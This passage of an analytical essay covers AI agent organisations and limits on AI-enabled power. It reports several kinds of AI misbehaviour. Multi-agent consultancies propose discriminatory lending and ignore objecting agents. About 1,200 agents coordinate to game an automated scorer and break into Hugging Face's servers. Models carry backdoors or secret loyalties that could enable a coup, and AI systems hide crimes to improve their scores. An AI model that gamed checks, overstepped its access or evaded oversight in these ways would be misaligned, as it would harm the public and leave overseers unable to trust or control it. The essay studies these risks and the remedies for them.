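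Ten of the tasks were for an imaginary consultancy, and each drew on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. It mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minorities, who often refinance or pay late. This task was based on Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. In the AI consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent had to imagine a discussion among the same roles before writing, so role-play is less likely to explain any difference between the two.

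In one run, the single agent refused to target poor borrowers and suggested fairer loans and financial advice instead. The organisation proposed looking for customers in postcodes where households earned less than $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. On scales from 1 to 7, the single agent's proposal scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value, while the organisation's scored 2.5 and 5.5.

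Seven AI models from different companies scored the responses. "Ethics" meant agreement with principles adapted from Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. With a model called Opus 4.1, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations across the ten consultancy tasks. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal earned nearly full marks. But without refusals the gap was still 2.27 points, so the proposals single agents wrote were less harmful even when they did what the client asked.

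Shen and colleagues also asked members of the public to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written each one. The raters were asked to judge what a proposal would do if carried out, whatever its tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The AI graders had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from a quirk of the AI graders, although each proposal had just one human rater, so agreement between human raters could not be measured.

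In the other two tasks, the agents wrote programs that Shen and colleagues could run, so no judge was needed. One program had to pick 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home. On average, the organisations' programs attracted more views and recommended more false stories. In the hospital task, they spent less and missed more cases of sepsis.

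### How a rule gets lost

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents assigned to search the web or project revenue just did their tasks. When an agent objected, others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the loan example, agents' concerns did reach the proposal, but they led to the documents for defending it to regulators. Some agents that noticed a problem added a caveat to the harmful plan instead of rejecting it.

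In one run of the news task, one agent described the program as minimising misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 44 were false, compared with 10 for the single agent. This looks more like a mix-up than a choice, since the same ranking would make sense in a tool that listed suspicious articles for checking. As at GM, an organisation can do harm because information gets lost between its parts, whatever its members want.

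The consultancy is a better example of an organisation whose goals differ from those of its members. In the notation *U* = *G* + *wW*, the single agent behaved as if it gave borrowers' welfare a substantial weight *w*, while the organisation, made up of copies of the same model, behaved as if *w* were much smaller. The consultancy resembles the heater company whose directors all cared about safety but only had to say whether a product was legal and would sell.

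An informal simulation, Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, ended in a similar way. Five agents ran the finance, engineering, operations, customer and compliance departments of an imaginary service company after an outage at a customer's site. The finance agent mentioned the timing of a release but left out the decision that had delayed it. The other agents built on that account, and the company's records eventually stated that it owed the customer nothing. All five agents received clear evidence to the contrary, but none corrected the records. A single agent given the same scenario kept the records accurate. The author had discarded several earlier scenarios because the team behaved too well in them, so the result shows that such drift can happen, but not that it is common.

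Shen and colleagues' explanation is also less certain than the gap itself, because they identified the causes by reading transcripts and did not remove a cause to see whether the gap shrank. They built 90 different consultancies, with between 3 and 16 agents and various chains of command, and found that the shape of the organisation made little difference. One might expect it to matter a lot if divided work were the whole explanation. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered most.

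An obvious remedy is to have agents check each other's work. In the software teams, a coder already needed another coder's approval before finishing a task, but the reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved. One reviewer had itself written a balanced way of ranking articles, yet it approved a colleague's version that favoured false ones. According to the paper's introduction, simple remedies based on review failed to close the gap. The paper gives no details of those experiments and leaves the search for remedies to future work, so it is weak evidence against review in general.

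### Other models and other measures

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when acting as an agent. The table shows how far organisations scored below single agents on ethics, with every score converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
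| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

A better-trained model nearly closed the gap in two settings. In the news task, single agents and organisations improved by about the same amount, so the gap stayed about the same. Even in the consultancy, a few of the organisations' proposals on building a car plant and influencing an election still scored very badly.

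Three more models gave mixed results. Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, single agents scored as badly on ethics as organisations did. Agents running on GPT-5-mini often could not format their emails correctly, so the organisations were less effective than a single agent. OpenAI did not train its models on Anthropic's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published rules. They found a difference in only some of the scenarios.

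These results explain why the paper's title became more cautious. A workshop listing gives it as *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the revised version changes "are" to "can be". The weaker claim is the right one because Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict, and in the software tasks no program could fully achieve both. The results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary work in which the same choice serves both.

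For the consultancy, "more effective" also means only that the proposals scored higher with AI graders, which had to act as a sceptical client who wanted costs cut as far as possible and results within three months. The graders also had to mark down proposals that switched to an easier or more ethical problem, so part of the conflict between the two scores came from the grading. No bank carried out any of the plans. One that did might have ended up paying a settlement like Countrywide's, which would have made the plan very expensive.

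Using a developer's rules to define ethics is a narrower problem. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open whether a proposal was really right or wrong. But they were asking whether behaviour trained into a single agent would survive in a group, and the rules behind the training are a sensible standard for that.

### Teams that do worse than their members

Much evidence suggests that teams of AI agents often perform poorly. A Google DeepMind preprint from late 2025 found that a team often does worse than one agent alone, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*. Teams did better when one agent directed the rest, and when agents could work on separate parts of a task at the same time, such as reviewing news reports and company filings for a financial analysis. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that, unlike human teams, teams of agents left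 to organise themselves failed to match their best member. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that agents tend to compromise with one another even when they all know which of them is the expert.

In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a technology company staffed by AI agents. The agents took 12 meetings to settle on a logo. After he asked about their weekends and logged off, they kept planning a hike together until they had used up $30 of prepaid credit.

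A bad reviewer can do more harm than no reviewer. LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart* describes an experiment on 116 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 91.4 per cent of them. When an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, could rewrite Claude's answers, the cost more than doubled and the success rate fell to 82.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 wrong answers but broke 13 right ones.

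This evidence limits Shen and colleagues' claim about effectiveness, but it does little to ease ethical concerns, because a team that performs badly can fail at the part of its job that protects people, as the news program did. The evidence also suggests that an AI organisation would need careful design to become a formidable agent. Zou's own teams, which have a lead scientist and a critic, have designed proteins that looked promising in simple laboratory tests.

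Careful design might also make a team more honest than its members. In *Artificial organisations*, Waites describes a system in which one agent drafts a document, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent found invented material in 52 per cent of drafts. When a task was impossible without making things up, the system tended to move from inventing material towards admitting that it could not do the task. Waites had no comparison group, so an agent working alone with more time might have done as well. But his system divides work as strictly as Shen and colleagues' consultancy did, and it makes one agent responsible for catching falsehoods. This is close to Madison's idea that an office will resist the others if that is its job. If the idea also holds for organisations of AI agents, dividing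 work is dangerous mainly when no agent's job includes considering the people who could get hurt.

Interacting in a group can also change the opinions that agents state. In simulations with nine language models, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that agents which behaved well individually could become stuck in bad positions because each conformed to the others. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that the effect did not grow steadily with the number of agents. These agents come to agree with the group, unlike the directors in List and Pettit's examples, who keep their own opinions while the company adopts a different one. Asking each agent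 for its opinion would therefore not reveal a disagreement. To detect the group's influence, a developer would have to compare the agents' answers with those the same model gives alone.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents began working together without being asked. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security exercises and had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and within days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems.

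Many of the agents had received an impossible exercise by accident. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A few agents became coordinators and handed out assignments, which others divided up and passed on. They developed shared words for claiming a resource or calling a halt, but conflicts still broke out. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for what they called the "collective".

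This collective meets List's conditions for agency to some extent. Its shared messages recorded beliefs about the world, including a false belief that the scorer would read each agent's record of its actions. It aimed to fool the scorer, and it acted on these beliefs and that aim. Its projects also continued after particular agents had stopped running.

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the collective was more than a crowd but less than a corporate agent. Agents treated its requests as reasons to act, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". But agents joined and left, some disobeyed, and the collective had no single procedure for making decisions and no way of answering for them. The most prominent coordinator was not the main one in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also remained a multitude by Hobbes's test, because no representative spoke for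 all of them.

A group can lack formal procedures and still be an agent, since List asks only whether something in the group works as a belief or a goal. His suggestion of comparing explanations is more useful than looking for procedures. Hundreds of agents had impossible exercises and wanted to pass them, so what each of them wanted is enough to explain most of what they did together. It is harder to explain in this way why some agents risked their own exercises. But recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose, so the sacrifice was often small. Some teams inside the collective had a coordinator, a plan and assigned work, which makes them better candidates for group agents than the collective as a whole.

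Many of the agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board, so this is not a good example of well-behaved agents turning bad in company. Working together clearly made them more capable. Wijk and colleagues judged that a single agent of similar skill probably could not have achieved what the group did. Being in a group may also have made them more willing to take part. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, and in their written reasoning they often acknowledged that this was wrong but treated helping their peers as worthwhile.

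The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they point out. The record was too long for people to read, so they relied on AI systems to read much of it.

### A company run by machines

OpenAI had launched all the agents in the July case, so it was clear which company was responsible for them. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents with different owners work together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and together they connect his house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the police arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits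 running the one that approved the plan.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs to identify AI agents in two ways. The first, which they call thin identity, traces each action to a human who can be held responsible. The second, thick identity, picks out lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever did the harm. They think thick identity is necessary because owners will often be unable to watch what their agents do.

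The "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a proposed new kind of company that identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each official act would need a secure digital certificate. The owner would first give this certificate to an AI manager, which could then let other agents use it for limited purposes.

A certificate would connect each act to an owner but would not by itself give an A-corp stable goals. Arbel and colleagues expect such goals to develop because AI agents need money and computing power to achieve anything. A manager would choose its subordinates carefully, because an agent with different goals might use its share of control to spend the A-corp's money on something else. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would have consistent goals and would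 obey the law to avoid losing money in court, even if none of their agents cared about the law.

The second half of this argument depends on selection, as Alchian's account of firms does, and has the same weaknesses. In particular, a badly run A-corp could do a great deal of damage before it disappeared. An A-corp's goals could also be consistent but harmful. If it obeyed the law only to save money, it would do so only where it expected to be caught breaking it. A manager that kept out every agent with different goals would also keep out agents that might object. Shen and colleagues' consultancies dropped objectors from the email list by habit, and an A-corp would have a financial reason to do the same.

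Chesterman thinks that states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so for now. He argues that a company is a group of human beings and its decisions can ultimately be traced to some of them, whereas an AI system's actions may puzzle even its makers. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" that would be liable for damage they caused. Chesterman objects that the maker of a self-driving car could then tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing.

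An A-corp would own assets it could lose, but perhaps not enough to make it careful. Suppose it has $10,000 and could spend $5,000 to remove a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost other people $1 million. The expected harm is $100,000, so the spending is worthwhile. But the A-corp can lose only the $10,000 it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1,000. If it cares only about its own resources, it will not spend the $5,000, even if it is certain to be caught. The owner would have to pay only if he could reasonably have prevented the accident, and Arbel and colleagues want A-corps because owners often cannot do so. In Akey and Appel's study of toxic waste, subsidiaries polluted more once their parent companies were better protected from having to pay for the clean-up.

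Chesterman would rather strengthen the existing rules by making AI systems' code traceable, requiring owners to supervise them, and ensuring money is available to pay for harm. That last requirement would fix much of what is wrong with A-corps if it applied to them too. He even allows that the law could create corporate structures for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability was open and followed the rules that bind other companies. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a company should be able to act with no human in charge. Having human owners does not settle this, because Berle and Means showed that a company's owners may control very little of it.

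Current law covers much of what businesses want AI agents to do. In the United States, statutes based on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognise contracts that software makes on someone's behalf, and the law generally treats the software's mistakes as the user's own. Delaware, however, requires a company's directors to be human. AI systems could therefore do almost all the work of a Delaware company today, but an A-corp with no human directors would need a new law.

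## Limiting AI-enabled power in states and companies (2025–2026)

A company whose AI systems all obey one person is alarming, as is a company with no human in charge. That person would have a great deal of AI-enabled power, which is power that a person, firm or state gains because AI does work that once required many people's cooperation. Suppose a city's police force replaces most of its officers with AI systems and robots. Its chief could order them to arrest the mayor. Even without a plot, the force could pursue a target number of arrests at the expense of innocent people, or the AI systems could hide unsolved crimes to improve their own scores, against the wishes of everyone in the force.

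These dangers need different limits, and a remedy for one can make another worse. If engineers trained the systems to do exactly what their operator intends, the systems would stop hiding crimes, but they would also help the chief arrest the mayor without hesitation. Requiring a judge's approval for such arrests would restrain the chief but leave the target for arrests in place. Dropping that target would help suspects but would not stop a chief who wanted to run the city.

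| Danger | Most direct limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A few people capture the institution | Nobody can direct its AI alone | Those who share control may all neglect outsiders |
| The institution's own ends harm people | Fines, competition and votes that change what it gains | Someone who seizes the state controls the fines and the votes |
| The AI systems pursue their own ends | Testing, monitoring and the means to switch them off | Whoever holds these controls gains power |

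### How AI could make a coup easier

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. The civil servants' refusal was a counterexample to Weber's view that a bureaucracy would work for anybody who got control of it.

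Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection, because AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could do much of these people's work for one person. Davidson, of the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, also discussed the paper in a long AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

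A head of state could have the army build drones and robots that obey him even when his orders break the law. Generals would be wary of such weapons but might rush them into service to keep up with a rival country. He might not need many of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. After seizing power, he could use AI to replace strikers and even his own supporters. In selectorate theory's terms, his winning coalition could shrink to little more than himself.

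The loyalty could also be secret. In the paper's illustration, the head of an American AI project in 2030 replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, and each generation passes it to the next. The army buys drones and tanks without knowing that they will obey him, and he eventually surrounds the White House with robots.

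Experiments support part of this story. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But this was a simple behaviour with a simple trigger. It would be much harder to build a system that schemed for one man in situations nobody had foreseen and passed that hidden loyalty on to later systems.

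A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves, perhaps citing security, and use millions of copies to design weapons or find loopholes in the constitution. This is more likely if AI speeds up AI research so much that the leading project pulls far ahead of its rivals.

All of this requires AI that can replace soldiers and officials. A president whose drones need human crews to fuel and repair them still depends on those crews. Davidson and his colleagues can answer that plotters need only a fraction of the armed forces, but the rest would then have to stand aside, and nobody knows whether human soldiers would do that when faced with robots.

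People who worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves raise another objection. If an AI takeover would be ten times worse than a human coup, a coup that ended the race to build AI might be the lesser evil. But a plotter could not easily use people to oversee his AI systems, because most people would oppose him. He would have to trust the systems to seize power and hand it to him, and a system with its own goals could keep it instead.

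Military competition is likely to reduce the number of people who can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies to armies Kulveit and colleagues' argument about people gradually losing influence. Commanders will choose a faster and perhaps cheaper AI system over a human crew, and a country that keeps the crew may look irresponsible. The paper suggests each country might do best to insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control, and asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can allow for human disobedience.

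A state can benefit from human judgement in a rival's military. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. His judgement protected Americans as well as Russians. But it is difficult to check that a rival has kept people in such roles, since an inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether a drone waits for a person's permission before it fires.

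### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to let outsiders test AI systems for secret loyalties, protect the systems from tampering, and train them not to help with coups. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power.

Refusal by AI would work differently from refusal by soldiers, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Suppose 100 soldiers receive an illegal order and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it. There is then an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. If 100 copies of a model each have the same 2 per cent chance, but either all expose the order or all obey it, the chance of exposure is still only 2 per cent. In practice, soldiers influence one another, so the difference is smaller. The similarity between copies can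 also help. If the training works, every copy refuses, and developers can test the model on thousands of invented orders beforehand.

But the people who own a model may be able to get around its refusals. AI companies sometimes train versions that refuse almost nothing, for research and testing, and a plotter with access to one could use it. Anyone who can retrain a model may also be able to remove its refusals. A leader who saw an opportunity for a coup could also abolish a safeguard or put his allies in charge of it. Davidson and his colleagues admit this, but think that leaders would need other people's consent to remove some safeguards, and that many would not consider a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity.

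People who try to seize power illegally rarely admit that they are breaking the law. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the arrest of three judges who have ruled it invalid. An AI system that follows only lawful orders must decide whether the president or the judges are right. Hobbes asked who could judge between a sovereign and his subjects, and here the judge would be the AI system or the company that trained it. A narrower rule would give the company less discretion. For example, the system could refuse to use force against courts, legislatures or voters, whatever legal argument it was given. Human police would then have to arrest any judge who really had taken bribes, but that seems a minor drawback.

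### Sharing access and sharing control

A coup is harder if the plotters' opponents have powerful AI too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within and between them. It also argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them early. A company that does not know whether it will win the AI race has a reason to agree that the winner must share power, but it loses that reason once it has won.

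Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a broader system of checks. They treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems approve loans, screen job applicants and decide what news people see. They do not claim that the systems are conscious or should be legal persons. They want to map how much power each kind of actor has over money, knowledge, public stories, official decisions and physical force, and then arrange institutions so that the four can check one another.

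This extends Madison's idea beyond government, but counting AI as a separate actor can mislead. When a bank's AI system refuses a loan, the power is mostly the bank's, and reformers who focus on the system may overlook the bank. Carvalho more usefully asks who controls the people who control the AI. Treating AI as a fourth actor makes more sense when systems act against their owners' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, where power is already divided to some extent.

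A follower of Hobbes would object that spreading AI widely arms the factions. This objection is stronger here than it was against Parliament, because advanced AI may help people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones. If ten groups have such AI, and each has a 1 per cent chance every year of causing a catastrophe with it, the yearly chance that at least one does so is nearly 10 per cent. If only the state had such AI, and was no more reckless than any one of the groups, the chance would be at most 1 per cent. But nobody could then resist the state if it turned on its subjects.

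The state can reduce this difficulty by sharing control of a system instead of giving everybody a copy. If two offices must both approve any dangerous use, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of approving an abuse, the chance that both approve it is 1 in 10,000. But the system will sometimes fail to act when it should, like Hobbes's mute assembly. If each office independently withholds approval in a tenth of real emergencies, the system stays idle in 19 per cent of them.

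American missile crews already require more than one officer to launch a missile. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so the rule protects against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. Hobbes's argument supports a state strong enough to stop private groups from making weapons with AI, but it gives much less support to letting one office command all the AI the state uses to stop them.

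### Who chooses the auditor

Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, or for refusals that someone has removed, if they can examine the model and its training data. Who hires the auditors also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Each factory normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

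An AI system's loyalty is hard to measure, and a system that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, so even an honest auditor can miss a fault. The auditor also needs to report to someone who can act on her findings. If she reports only to the company, and its chief executive is hiding the fault, her findings may go no further.

### Rivals and damages

Competition policy could keep any one company from gaining enough AI to dominate a country. Carvalho argues that American antitrust law, which began with the Sherman Act of 1890, originally aimed to limit concentrated economic and political power in order to protect democracy. Regulators did not narrow the aim to consumer welfare until the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks the narrower aim is fine when a merger cannot threaten democracy. When the American phone companies Sprint and T-Mobile merged in 2020, for instance, the main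 risk was higher prices or worse service. But a company whose AI did most of a country's thinking could be dangerous even if it charged very little.

Breaking up a dominant company makes it harder for a few people to capture everything, but it can also push each of the new companies to cut corners. A company with five close rivals loses more by stopping to fix a fault than a monopoly does.

Liability addresses corner-cutting more directly. As the DuPont case showed, a company interested only in profit has more reason to prevent a harm when the damages, *L*, or the chance of being caught, *p*, goes up. But if an AI system does something that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, it may be unclear who should pay.

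List proposed that regulators allow an autonomous AI system in high-stakes uses only if engineers have built it to act as a moral agent, or someone has taken on liability for what it does, or both. For example, a hospital that let an AI system choose treatments might agree in advance to pay for the system's mistakes.

A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both conditions. It argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because such AI is hard to build and there are many other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to take on liability fills the gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold that group responsible, so the agreement itself adds little justification. That point is fair in theory, but an agreement is still useful in practice because an injured patient knows whom to sue.

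The "or" in List's rule is more of a problem, because it would allow a system with no moral sense as long as somebody could pay for the damage, and nobody could compensate for a million deaths. For harms on that scale, a regulator would want more than either condition alone. Liability is even less effective against a coup, because a plotter who wins can appoint the judges, so for him *p* is close to zero.

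### What a charter and a board can do

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to build limits into their own corporate structures. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and in 2019 added a company that capped investors' profits. The charity's board, which controlled the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the board had left.

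The board had full legal control, but the company could not function without its staff, which gave them power too. Employees can use such power to support or oppose a safeguard, and here they opposed one. If AI systems had been doing most of the research, the board might have won. But the same systems could also let a chief executive ignore employees who thought he was the danger.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. The change removed the cap on profits. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before letting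 the change go ahead. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, and a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.

This puts some of what the old purpose clauses did back into the charter. It requires directors to give other people's welfare a positive weight, *w*, but "balance" does not specify how much. Enforcement is also weak. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and they generally need at least 2 per cent of the shares. The two attorneys general can enforce the conditions they negotiated, but a member of the public harmed by an AI system cannot. When the change took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

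Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. This makes the separation between those who choose directors and those who profit clearer than it is at OpenAI. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In both companies, directors who dismissed a chief executive would also need someone to cut off his access to the AI systems, and their vote might have no effect if the systems accepted instructions only from him.

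### Whether a company can afford to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No company has such a lead in a close race, so a company with this policy need not stop when the temptation to hurry is strongest. People who think that firms cannot act against competitive pressure can cite this change as a strong example.

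Six months later Anthropic did halt outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pause its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks that summer.

So the claim that firms cannot hold back is false for periods of a few weeks. This is consistent with Alchian's argument, because competition removes companies that lose money year after year, not those that lose most of a month. Neither pause was long enough to test whether a company could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

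The pauses may also have been the profitable choice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Another such case could have led to lawsuits and driven customers away. A long, expensive delay to prevent a harm that nobody could trace to the company would be better evidence that it puts safety first.

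### A voluntary accord and binding laws

If every company must stop for the same fault, none falls behind by stopping. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's current term for AI. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to use an independent outside auditor and to have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed.

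The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Unless they agree otherwise, each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

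The accord also mainly addresses AI systems that misbehave. The companies promise that their technology will behave "as intended", but a system with a secret loyalty to a chief executive behaves as he intended. The board committee is the accord's best protection against this, because the chief executive would have to deceive its members as well as the auditor.

Several laws already bind companies, though they cover different things:

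| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None |
| Illinois employment law | Employers | No discriminatory use of AI; tell workers when using it | Compensation and civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | The largest AI developers | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
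| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | Companies that provide these models in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

The Illinois rules, in force since January 2026, forbid employers from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Shen and colleagues' AI consultancy proposed a similar method for finding borrowers. The rules restrain companies that would discriminate to save money or for convenience, but they do not address coups.

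New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest fine for a first offence would be $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while the EU's could be $600 million. The New York fine alone would hardly change what such a company did. But the duty to report incidents quickly makes it more likely that somebody finds out, which raises *p*, and a public report can cost a company more in lost business than the fine does.

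Governments can weaken binding rules too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. But a government has to change a law or defeat it in court openly, while a company can let a voluntary promise lapse, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

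None of these rules covers military AI, the case that worries Davidson and his colleagues most. The EU's law exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the laws in Illinois and New York regulate employers and developers, not armies. Legislatures could refuse to fund autonomous forces that all came from one supplier or all obeyed one person. In 1689 the English Bill of Rights made it illegal for the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and a legislature could apply the same rule to autonomous forces.
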